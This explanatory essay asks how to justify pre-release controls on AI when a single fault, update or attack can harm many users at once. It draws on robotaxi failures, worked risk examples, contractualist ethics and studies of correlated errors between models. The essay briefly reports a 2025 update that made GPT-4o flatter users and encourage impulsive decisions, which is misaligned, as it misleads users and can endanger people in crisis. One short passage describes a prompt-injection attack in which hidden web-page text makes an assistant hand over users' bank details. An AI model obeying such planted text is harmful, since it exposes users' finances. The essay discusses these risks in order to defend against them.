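# Justifying controls on AI before release when one failure can harm many users at once

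## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A pre-deployment control on artificial intelligence (AI) is a requirement that a developer must meet before it releases a system widely. The developer may have to test the system for dangerous behaviour, get a regulator's approval, or give a few thousand people access before everyone else. These controls cost money and delay products that people want to use, so anyone who proposes one needs to justify it. A common justification is that the control reduces the risk to each user, and that this reduction is worth more to the user than the expense and delay.

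Suppose two AI products each give every user a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a given year. The first kills people one at a time, through a wrong drug dose or a missed symptom. The second rarely kills anyone, but one fault could kill a million people in a day. If we justify controls by each person's safety, only that person's odds matter. Those odds are equal, so this justification seems to support the same controls on both products. Yet most of us would want to be more careful with the second. Either we are mistaken to want this, or there is some reason for control that doesn't depend only on one person's odds.

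### One car and a hundred cars

Driverless taxis have already failed both individually and in large numbers at once, though without deaths in the cases below. In August 2025 a car run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, drove past barriers and warning signs in Chongqing and fell into a construction trench. Residents used a ladder to get the passenger out unharmed. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped at once in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of a ring road. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), the company had a little over 1,000 cars in the city, so roughly a tenth of the fleet failed together. Gioino (2026) reports in *Fortune* that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

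Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, said afterwards that driverless cars may be safer than human drivers on average and can "still go wrong in completely new ways". Both can be true, because an average over millions of rides doesn't measure how many go wrong on the same evening.

The Wuhan stoppage was a shared failure, meaning a single fault, attack or update that harms many users through the same system. A shared failure can also start outside the system. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across several neighbourhoods. Robotaxis run by Waymo, an American operator, treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and many of them asked the company's remote staff to confirm what to do. Each request was sensible, but there were too many for the staff to handle at once, and dozens of cars stopped where they were and blocked the streets.

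Insurers also worry about financial losses that arrive together. Tom's Hardware quotes Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, who thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself), but not a thousand losses at once from a fault at a common supplier. Insurers have their own reason to fear simultaneous losses, because they can go bankrupt, and a thousand losses also add up to much more than one. The puzzle about the two products is harder because their expected harm is the same.

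### The running example

This example uses invented numbers so that the expected harm can be held fixed. An imaginary AI assistant has 100 million users, which is modest today, since OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users a week. Faults in the imaginary assistant give each user a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any year.

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If 100 million users each face a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, the expected number of deaths is 100 a year. The word "expected" can mislead, because the expected value may almost never occur. It can even be impossible, as with a roll of a fair die, which has an expected value of 3.5.

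The same 100 expected deaths can come about in very different ways, and three of them will do for the argument.

| Pattern | What can happen in a year | One user's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each user separately faces a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of death | 1/1,000,000 | 100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 |
| B | There is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw that kills 1% of users, or one million people | 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 | 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 |
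| C | There is a 1-in-1,000,000 chance that every user dies | 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 100 |

In pattern A, around a hundred people die every year. In pattern B, a million people die in one year out of 10,000, and nobody dies in the other years. A user who cared only about surviving the year would have no reason to prefer either pattern.

### Independence and correlation

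The deaths in pattern A are independent, so whether one user dies doesn't affect whether another does. Mathematically, two events are independent when the chance that both happen is the product of their separate chances. Under pattern A, the chance that a given pair of the assistant's users both die this year is therefore one in a million times one in a million, or one in a trillion.

Under pattern B, multiplying the two users' individual chances of dying no longer gives the chance that both die. Both die only if the flaw occurs, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and both are among the 1% of users it kills. If the victims are random, the chance that both are among them is 1 in 100 times 1 in 100. The chance that both users die is therefore 1 in 100 million, which is 10,000 times the chance under pattern A. Under pattern C, the chance that both die is 1 in a million, the same as the chance that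 either one dies.

Harms are correlated when harm to one person makes harm to others more likely. In pattern A, a user who hears that a stranger has died from the assistant's faults learns nothing about their own risk. In pattern B, the user learns that the flaw has occurred, so their own risk rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. In pattern C, the user learns that they will die too.

The expected number of deaths is the same whether the deaths are independent or correlated, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. Multiplying one user's risk by the number of users therefore gives 100 for every pattern of deaths. The step that needs checking comes later, when someone treats that expected total as a complete description of the harm.

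### Judging before and after the outcome

Writers on risk distinguish judging a policy ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, from judging it ex post, by how people actually fare. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, raises an obvious difficulty with judging ex post: what can it mean to go by outcomes when one has to decide before they are known?

Part of the answer is that we can often foresee how harms will be spread without foreseeing who will suffer them. Steuwer takes two cases from a series by another philosopher, Michael Otsuka. In both, a government can avert a disaster in two ways. In one, a man in Florida loses a leg, and in the other, 40 million Californians face a new danger. The cases differ only in what that danger is. In the first case, a giant roulette wheel drops a ball that kills exactly one Californian. In the second, a separate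 gun points at each Californian, with a one-in-40-million chance of firing. Each Californian has the same chance of dying in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is always one. But the wheel is certain to kill someone, while with the guns there is about a 63% chance that at least one person dies and a 26% chance that at least two do.

The wheel and the guns are alike if we judge them ex ante and compare only the odds each person faces. Someone who judges ex post can tell them apart because the range of foreseeable outcomes differs, even though no victim can be identified yet. The same reasoning applies to Pattern B of the running example. We can foresee that if the flaw kills anyone it will kill a million users, without knowing which ones. Philosophers disagree about whether that should change the judgement.

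Lawyers use "ex ante" and "ex post" differently, to describe when the law steps in. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classes licensing, testing before release and restrictions on a system's capabilities as ex ante measures, because they aim to prevent harm. Duties to report incidents or take down content are ex post, because they respond to it. The right to sue for damages has elements of both, since damages compensate the victim afterwards and the prospect of paying them makes a company more careful beforehand. The lawyers' and philosophers' senses are easy to confuse, but a person can favour rules before release for reasons that are wholly ex post in the philosophers' sense, for instance that it is worth giving up almost anything to avoid a million deaths in one day.

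### The main kinds of control

Most pre-deployment controls begin with finding out what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two common methods. Evaluations are standard tests, some of which check for dangerous skills such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and search for weaknesses, which lets them adapt their search to the particular system. If a red team finds nothing, the risk may still be high, because teams with little time or limited access often miss bugs. Governments do some of this testing too. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that a federal centre has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, under agreements that now cover five developers. Such testing remains voluntary in the United States, as does the newer scheme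 for measuring hacking ability described in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

Test results matter only if someone acts on them. In an if-then commitment, a developer sets a threshold in advance and promises to add safeguards, or to stop, if a model crosses it. A developer can also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A stricter arrangement gives the decision to someone other than the developer. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) compares AI with medicines, for which American law requires clinical trials under a framework that the regulator sets. Requiring approval also lets a government stop a technology from spreading further after a failure, as Beijing did when it suspended new approvals a few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage.

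Other controls limit how many people can use a system, or which people can use it. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group and widens access as confidence grows. The developer can also vet users, or offer the system only through an online service that it can change or withdraw. In 2026, the developer Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the general public because of the cybersecurity risks.

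The scale of possible harm already affects official advice about when to use these tools. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing and red-teaming before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the consequences "may be widespread and difficult to reverse". It also recommends that developers keep the ability to hand control to a human, roll a system back or shut it down. Few governments seem ready to require these measures. Of the 24 countries in its survey, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

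Curl and Rozenshtein give two grounds for that advice, that a harm is widespread and that it is hard to undo. In the running example, only the first could justify treating pattern B more strictly than pattern A. A death is equally final in both patterns, so irreversibility is a reason to prevent both.

### Two controls and their prices

The imaginary assistant's regulator can choose between two controls. Each removes 90% of the risk, whichever pattern is true, so a user's yearly chance of death falls from one in a million to one in ten million and the expected deaths fall from 100 to 10. These figures are the same whether a control makes the flaw in pattern B rarer or makes it kill fewer people. The cheaper control costs $5 per user per year, or $500 million in total, and the more expensive one costs $12 per user per year, or $1.2 billion.

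Comparing these costs with the benefit requires a money value for reduced risk. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will give up for small reductions in their chance of dying. In this example, it is $10 million. Removing nine-tenths of a one-in-a-million risk is then worth $9 a year to each user (0.0000009 × $10,000,000), and $900 million to all of them. The cheap control costs $4 less per user than this benefit, while the expensive one costs $3 more.

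The $10 million value of a life is only an illustration, and the expensive control fails only if the value is below about $13.3 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, now puts the value at $14.2 million. At that value, the benefit is $12.78 per user and the expensive control passes. The lower figure is useful because it makes the expensive control fail on the ordinary calculation, so any case for it has to rest on something other than the value of a life.

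The cheap control is worth having under all three patterns, so one can defend it without mentioning clustering. But the law may not need to require it. If a control is worth $9 to each user and costs $5, developers might adopt it without being told to, or users might insist on it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that the market will bring this about where harm is diffuse, because AI companies are under pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of what their systems do. The pattern may determine whether liability after the event would be enough to correct that or whether the law must require the control before release.

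Whether the expensive control is justified depends on clustering. Under pattern A, it costs more than it is worth. Kolt proposes that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should put greater weight on worst-case outcomes, and on that view the control might still be justified under pattern B or C. To close the gap between $9 and $12 in the example, deaths that occur together would have to count for at least a third more than the same number of deaths that occur separately.

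## Making the case from each person's expected safety

We can read the sums for the imaginary assistant as a total for all its users, or as a trade for each one, who pays $5 for the cheap control and gets $9 worth of safety. The second reading supports a stronger claim because it gives each user a reason of their own to accept the control, and nobody has to take a loss so that others can gain.

### Why small complaints don't add up

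The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory, contractualism, on reasons of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only objections that a single person can make on their own behalf count, and we compare them one pair at a time. A person's objection to a principle fails if every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else.

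Steuwer retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. Scanlon doesn't add up the viewers' annoyance, though with enough viewers the total would outweigh Jones's pain. No viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of football, so none has an objection nearly as strong as his.

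The same rule excludes totals from both sides of an argument about AI. If a control would cost users $1.2 billion in total but each user only $12, its developer can cite only the $12 loss. Likewise, supporters of the control can't cite a hundred expected deaths, because no one person suffers them all. We have to weigh the $12 against the objection one user could make to going without the control, and that objection depends on when we ask.

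### Judging by outcomes forbids too much

Suppose we judge whether driving is permissible after we know whom it has harmed. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob benefits from cars all his life until a driver who has done nothing wrong kills him while he is walking his dog. Bob would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive. A ban would have inconvenienced everyone else, but in a pairwise comparison, Bob's objection to dying is stronger than any other person's objection to being inconvenienced. By this reasoning, driving is wrong, and so is anything else that many people do and that occasionally kills someone.

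Several philosophers think this makes the ex post version of the theory untenable. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes Elizabeth Ashford's warning that it would be "extremely burdensome" to avoid every remote risk to people who don't benefit from what we do. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the alternative is no better for contractualists. If people know how their own lives will turn out, someone will reject virtually every principle. If they don't know, and risks and benefits fall evenly, each person will choose roughly what someone who added up the benefits would choose.

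James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, faces the same choice and prefers the ex ante version. He adds that a driver may reasonably ignore the chance of killing someone on one trip to the shops, but an authority that makes rules for thousands of trips can see the larger pattern and may have to act on it. A developer with 100 million users is in much the same position as the authority.

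Judged by outcomes, the assistant is hard to justify under pattern A. Around a hundred users die each year, about ten would die even with the $12 control, and dying is a stronger objection than having to live without an assistant. Endörfer, who defends the ex post view, gives such objections a full-strength veto only when the harm is almost certain to happen to somebody, as it is under pattern A. Under pattern B, the chance that anyone dies in a given year is only 1 in 10,000, so the veto does not apply and the victims' objections may count for less. Judging by outcomes therefore supports less caution about the mass disaster in pattern B than about the deaths in pattern A.

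### A million children and three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging objections by people's prospects. In his main case, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the case in full and scores a life in full health at 10, death at 0 and, for the sake of argument, a life with one paralysed leg at 8.

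| Vaccine | What happens | Expected value for one child | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | 8 | 8,000,000 |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others | 9.99 | 9,990,000 |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive in full health, and 1,000 whose names we know will die | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 | 9,990,000 |

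If only one child, Ann, is ill and we care only about what is good for her, we should choose Vaccine 2. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain, while Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0, or 9.99. The exact score for life with a paralysed leg makes little difference, because Vaccine 1 would be better only if that score were above 9.99.

Frick then applies the same reasoning to the other 999,999 children. Each has the same odds as Ann, so Vaccine 2 is the best choice for each of them, and the policy is a million single-person choices made at once. The general rule, called the ex ante Pareto principle, is to choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected value than any other option. We could defend choosing Vaccine 2 even to a child who dies, because it was the best choice for that child when we had to decide. If we had chosen Vaccine 1, we could not say that to any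 child. This argument persuaded Scanlon, who had originally judged by outcomes and who credited an early version of Frick's paper when he changed his mind.

Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. Someone who adds up the benefits ranks Vaccines 2 and 3 equally, above Vaccine 1. Frick puts Vaccine 3 last because each of the thousand doomed children can object to certain death, and that objection isn't discounted by any chance of survival. His view therefore differs from adding up benefits, which Fried suspects is what much contractualist reasoning amounts to. The two approaches give the same answer where everyone has the same odds, and Fried thinks most cases of bodily harm are like that.

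### Where independence comes in

One reply to Frick is that a million children differ from one because, with a million, somebody is certain to die. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes Frick's answer. If Clara, choosing only for herself, takes Vaccine 2 and is unlucky, she has no complaint. Frick sees no reason why a child with the same odds should have a complaint in the case of the million merely because someone else would have died if she hadn't.

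The mistake in that question is the assumption that another child would have died in her place. Frick stipulates that the children's outcomes are independent, so one child's survival makes no difference to any other child. The assumption would be true of a lottery that has to kill exactly one person, like the roulette wheel over California. Defenders of the argument from certain loss, among whom Suikkanen counts Michael Otsuka and Sune Holm, don't need it here, because they can say that some child or other was practically certain to die.

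The slip does little damage to Frick's main argument, which doesn't require the children's risks to be independent. Ann's expected value of 9.99 depends only on her own possible outcomes and their probabilities. If all the doses of Vaccine 2 came from one vat, with a 0.1% chance that the vat was useless and every child died, the expected value for Ann and every other child would still be 9.99, and the ex ante Pareto principle would still select Vaccine 2.

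If the children's outcomes are independent, the number of deaths has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32, so it will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. With one vat, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that no child dies and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all million do. Independence makes the total predictable, but it doesn't make the vaccine better for any one child. It even helps Frick's opponents, because it makes it almost certain that some children will die, which is not true with one vat. When we divide the policy into a million single choices, we keep each child's odds but lose all information about how the children's outcomes are linked.

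The assistant's users are in the same position as the children. Either control is worth $9 to each user under patterns A, B and C, so the $5 control passes in all three and the $12 control fails in all three. If a developer objects to the $12 control, a regulator who relies on this argument can't reply that pattern B might kill a million people in a day.

The Pareto principle strictly requires every user to gain, but some users value the extra safety at less than $5. Scanlon's theory handles unusual tastes by relying on what people in a given position generally have reason to want. Poor users are a harder case than eccentric ones, because $5 may really matter more to them.

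### People who never use the system

Frick's argument is persuasive partly because the children who run the risk are the ones who get the benefit. Many AI systems don't meet this condition. A driverless taxi can hit a pedestrian who never takes taxis, and a criminal can use an AI assistant to help rob someone who has never used one.

In an example the encyclopedia adapts from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, debris from an aeroplane kills Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path. Even before the accident, Jeb could object that he ran a risk and expected nothing in return. Perhaps the best contractualist answer is to judge broader principles than one about flying, because Jeb does benefit from living in a society where people can pursue their own goals, even when that puts small risks on others. James is more guarded, and says that a general benefit isn't enough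 if somebody has a reasonable complaint about the risk itself. For AI, the broad answer seems strongest where the risk to outsiders is small and the developer has already taken the affordable precautions.

Non-users can change whether the expensive control is justified. Suppose the running example also includes people who never use the assistant but face the same one-in-a-million risk from its faults, and that only users pay. The $12 control leaves each user $3 worse off and each non-user $9 better off. If we add up gains and losses, the control is justified once there are more than about 33 million non-users. If we compare objections in pairs, it seems to be justified with just one non-user, because $9 is more than $3. It would be strange to leave users nearly $300 million worse off in total to give one non-user $9 worth of safety, so contractualists need some reason why objections this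 slight don't decide the question. With more than about 33 million non-users, both methods favour the control.

### Paying people for the risk or for the injury

Jeb's prospects improve if an accident becomes less likely or if we promise to compensate him for one. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't require the right kind of compensation. In his version of the case, Jeb loses an arm, and ten million people under flight paths each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of a similar injury. We could pay $500,000 to each injured person, which Endörfer assumes would fully make up for the harm. Or we could pay everyone $0.50 in advance and nothing afterwards.

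Both schemes are worth $0.50 to each person in expectation, and both have an expected cost of $5 million. A risk-neutral person who looks only at prospects has no reason to prefer the first. If the advance payment rises to $1, everyone should prefer the second. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb, after he loses his arm, that he has had his dollar.

One reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that they would still prefer a large enough payment in advance, perhaps $10,000. That would cost $100 billion in total, but contractualists consider only what each contributor pays. Even so, each of 100 million passengers would have to pay $1,000, and could reasonably object when insurance would cost a few cents. Endörfer's objection does succeed where people are nearly neutral about risk, or where so many people share the bill that nobody notices their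 part of it.

Another reply is that we have a general duty to help people in trouble. Endörfer thinks this leaves the ex ante view in a dilemma. If the duty only requires driving Jeb to hospital, the view is still callous. If it also requires replacing his lost income, defenders of the ex post view could appeal to it too and would no longer have to conclude that flying should be banned, so the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

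The dispute shows that safety tests and payments are interchangeable under the per-person argument, so a developer could offer users money instead of a control. With the assistant, the developer would at least have to pay in advance, because no later payment can compensate someone who has died. Endörfer accepts that his own view remains demanding in such cases, and suggests that perhaps we shouldn't draw flight paths over people's homes.

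### People we can identify beforehand

The average risk can be low even when some people are in the position of the thousand doomed children. Suppose the assistant's hundred expected deaths are all among 1,000 users with a kidney disease, because its advice on drug doses is wrong for them. The average risk is still one in a million, but each of these users has a 1-in-10 chance of dying. Their objection would justify a control that cost everyone far more than $12.

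The developer may not know whether such a group exists. According to Rüger, Frick would permit a vaccine that is bound to fail for some children if it would be very expensive to find out which ones, because there are limits to what we must spend on information. This excuse does not seem to apply when a test is cheap, which gives contractualists a direct argument for testing before release. Rüger, Steuwer, and Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve deny that merely not knowing who the victim is weakens the complaint at all.

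Developers also learn things after release. Frick says that every stage of a risky activity must be justifiable to each person at the time, which Suikkanen calls a decomposition test. Frances Kamm's ambulance cases, described in the encyclopedia, show why this is plausible. A city may let ambulances speed if that saves five patients for every pedestrian killed, but many people think it may not forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if the delay will kill five patients. Similarly, a developer that learns which users a fault is harming can't defend itself by citing the odds from before it knew.

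Identified people can object to controls as well. Suppose a control delays an AI diagnostic tool by a year, and a particular patient has a rare disease that only this tool can find in time. Without it, she has an even chance of dying. If the tool is as risky and as widely used as the assistant, releasing it without the control adds 0.9 in a million to an ordinary user's risk of death. The patient's objection to the control is therefore more than 500,000 times as strong as an ordinary user's objection to release without it, yet the control would prevent 90 expected deaths.

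Health services have faced a similar choice over HIV drugs, which can treat people who are ill or protect others from infection. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that all lives have equal worth, so identified patients should get no priority over the unknown people whom prevention would save. Frick examines their argument critically in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, and Macklin and Cowan (2012) favor treating patients in *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*. Critics object that contractualism seems to require curing one patient even when vaccinating many others would save more lives. An abstract published by the Australian National University replies that this objection gets contractualism backwards.

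The patient's doctor can often be allowed to use software while everyone else waits because, unlike a dose of a scarce drug, her copy doesn't leave less for others. A control that doesn't allow this exception will be very hard to justify to the patient.

### Whether other people's losses make one's own worse

In Ann's sum, her death scores 0 however many other children die. Steuwer defends the underlying assumption that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not many others die too. But an injury can be more dangerous when many people are injured at once, because hospitals run out of beds. A city's hospitals can treat one person poisoned by a faulty AI system, but not most of 100,000 people poisoned on the same day. Suppose the poisoning kills 1 in 10 of those who get treatment and half of those who don't. Then a user with the same chance of being poisoned has up to five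 times the chance of dying when the poisonings are simultaneous. Whoever does the sum can include this in the per-person argument by using the right odds.

James allows that each of us has a personal interest in what kind of society we live in, including its security and wealth. Under pattern B, 99 million users would survive a disaster that killed a million people, and the $9 counts only their own risk of death, not what they would suffer as survivors. If the expensive control works by making the flaw rarer, it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.00009. This would close the $3 gap if each user considered living through the disaster as bad as losing about $33,000, which is plausible if it damaged the economy or killed people they knew. Under pattern C no users survive, so the argument adds nothing to the control's value for them.

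### How good the odds have to be

All these calculations assume a risk of one in a million. Frick uses "probability" to mean the probability that the evidence supports, and for a new AI system the evidence may support only a wide range. If the risk to each user is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, removing 90% of it is worth between $0.90 and $90. The cheap control breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 1.8 million and the expensive one at 1 in 750,000. These risks differ by a factor of only 2.4, and testing before release is unlikely to be precise enough to tell them apart.

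The pattern of deaths affects what we can learn from experience. One year of use would produce about a hundred deaths under pattern A, enough to estimate the risk to within about 20%, but almost certainly none under pattern B. If the yearly chance of the flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of ten years without a death is 99.9%. If it is 1 in 1,000, that chance is still 99%, so ten years without a death would hardly help us tell which figure is right. Yet if the flaw's yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the expensive control would be worth $90 a year to each user, more than seven times its price.

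## Checking whether the failures are independent

A regulator can't wait for deaths to show which pattern the imaginary assistant follows, so it has to look at what the users have in common and work out whether any of it could hurt many of them in one event.

Shared exposure means that many people depend on the same thing, such as one model or one data centre. Shared error means that separate copies or products go wrong on the same input. Neither proves simultaneous harm, in which one event hurts many people. Suppose the assistant always gives a fatally wrong dose for one rare drug. All 100 million users depend on the model and every copy of it makes the error, but if only two people a week ask about that drug, the developer can correct the answer after the first few deaths. The same error about a common painkiller could kill thousands before anyone noticed.

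The deaths from the rare drug aren't strictly independent, because the first is evidence that the next person who asks is in danger. They just happen slowly, so a regulator who fears a million deaths in a day needs to know how fast the harm would occur, as well as whether it has a common cause.

### One model behind every copy

The copies of a model that serve different users normally run on the same weights, the numbers set during training, so a fault in the weights is in every copy. But the same weights can produce a safe answer for one user and a dangerous one for another, depending on what each user types, what information the assistant has about them, and some randomness deliberately added when the model generates text.

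Testers can measure this before release by asking the model a dangerous question several hundred times, varying the wording and the details of the user, and counting the bad answers. If nearly every answer is bad, most people who ask will get the same bad advice. The developer then has to estimate how many people would ask on the same day. Figures from an ordinary week may be far too low, since a heatwave or a food poisoning scare could prompt millions of people to ask the same thing at once.

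Harms mostly affect one person at a time when they depend on something unusual about that person's case, such as a rare combination of illnesses or a blurred photograph of a rash.

### Updates that reach everyone at once

The clearest example of simultaneous harm from an update didn't involve AI. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software, and they crashed. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, puts the number at about 8.5 million. CrowdStrike says it withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the program on some of their machines, but that setting didn't cover files of this kind, so a firm that thought it had staggered its updates could still get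 this one on all its machines at once.

OpenAI had a milder failure in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says it completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, and that the withdrawal took about a day. Its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

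The flattery was a shared error because the update changed the model for everyone who used it. OpenAI said that the new version could also fuel anger or encourage impulsive decisions. That is dangerous for someone in a crisis, though only annoying for most people. The episode is good evidence that a shared error can pass ordinary tests, but it doesn't show that all of ChatGPT's users were harmed at once.

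AI may also make simultaneous updates more common in other software. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws, which pushes organisations to update the same systems at the same time.

A regulator can look for this kind of failure by asking the developer to list every way it can change the assistant's behaviour, including editing instructions and filters without changing the weights. For each one, the developer should know how many users receive a change in the first hour and how long the change takes to reverse. The harm stays mostly individual if few people use the affected feature, or if people install the update at different times.

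### One attack that works on every copy

An attacker can search for a fault and use it on every user in the same afternoon, while accidents happen only when users run into the fault by chance. Suppose the imaginary assistant reads web pages for its users, and an attacker finds hidden text that makes one copy hand over a user's bank details. The attacker can put that text on a popular page, and it will probably work on many of the copies that open the page. Without an attacker, the same weakness might have caused only a few scattered losses.

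Rival products may have the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, warns that ways of evading one model can also work on others, and that attackers can poison public data on which several companies train. Red teams can test how far this applies to a particular system by saving each attack that works and replaying it against other accounts, earlier versions and competitors' models.

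An attack mostly affects one person at a time if it needs something specific to each victim, such as a password or a recording of a relative's voice. This limit weakens if the attacker can collect such things automatically.

### Different products with the same weaknesses

Products from different companies may not fail independently. This concern is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

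*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives a mathematical model of monoculture, a comparison computer security experts had long used. In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can use its own human assessor or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under two fairly mild conditions, the algorithm can be just accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, even though both would make better hires on average if both used people. This happens because the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's next choice. If the algorithm has ranked a good candidate too low, both firms miss that person, whereas a separate assessor would give the candidate another chance.

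This result concerns the average quality of decisions and requires no sudden shock, so it isn't evidence that monoculture causes disasters. Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that the critics exaggerate even the ordinary harms. They point out that if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job however many algorithms the employers use. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring.

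Hedden and Raghavan's argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. They accept that using a variety of algorithms would get more people hired if every employer hired anyone who scored above a set mark. Physical safety is more like that case, because the number of deaths isn't fixed in advance. They also argue that a fault in an algorithm may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses the same one, and that point does apply to physical safety.

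*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether competing models make the same mistakes, using the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another set of about 12,000 questions, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

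Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people at random and independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared error can't explain the whole difference.

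The same doubt applies to the multiple-choice results, since models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data from the same two sources; Garg had also worked on the earlier study. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

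Jo and colleagues show that the correction can hide the correlation an analyst is trying to find. The analyst has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models have the same blind spot, the questions that fall in it look hard. OpenAI's models seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, but the correlation reappeared as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models. They conclude that they can't yet say which explanation is right.

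A regulator has less need than a researcher to know whether the failures are independent. If two people put the same question to two products and both products are wrong, both people may be hurt, whether the models learned from the same bad data or the question was hard. The cause matters more in choosing a remedy, because switching to a different model may avoid an error learned from bad data but won't help if the question is hard for every model.

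Comparing models in pairs can also miss the worst case, in which they all fail. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions. If their failures are independent, any two fail together on a quarter of the questions and all three on an eighth. But all three could instead fail together on a quarter of the questions, with each failing alone on another quarter. Each model would still fail half the time, and any two would still fail together on a quarter of the questions. Comparing pairs would not reveal that all three fail together twice as often as they would if their failures were independent.

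In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pair of language models predicted 2.3%. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models. Even so, the result suggests that switching between models offers less protection than their pairwise correlations imply.

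Other measurements vary widely with the task and the models. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between two models' errors, and 1 means a perfect one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Yet *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while several other models averaged 0.90 with one another on the same tasks.

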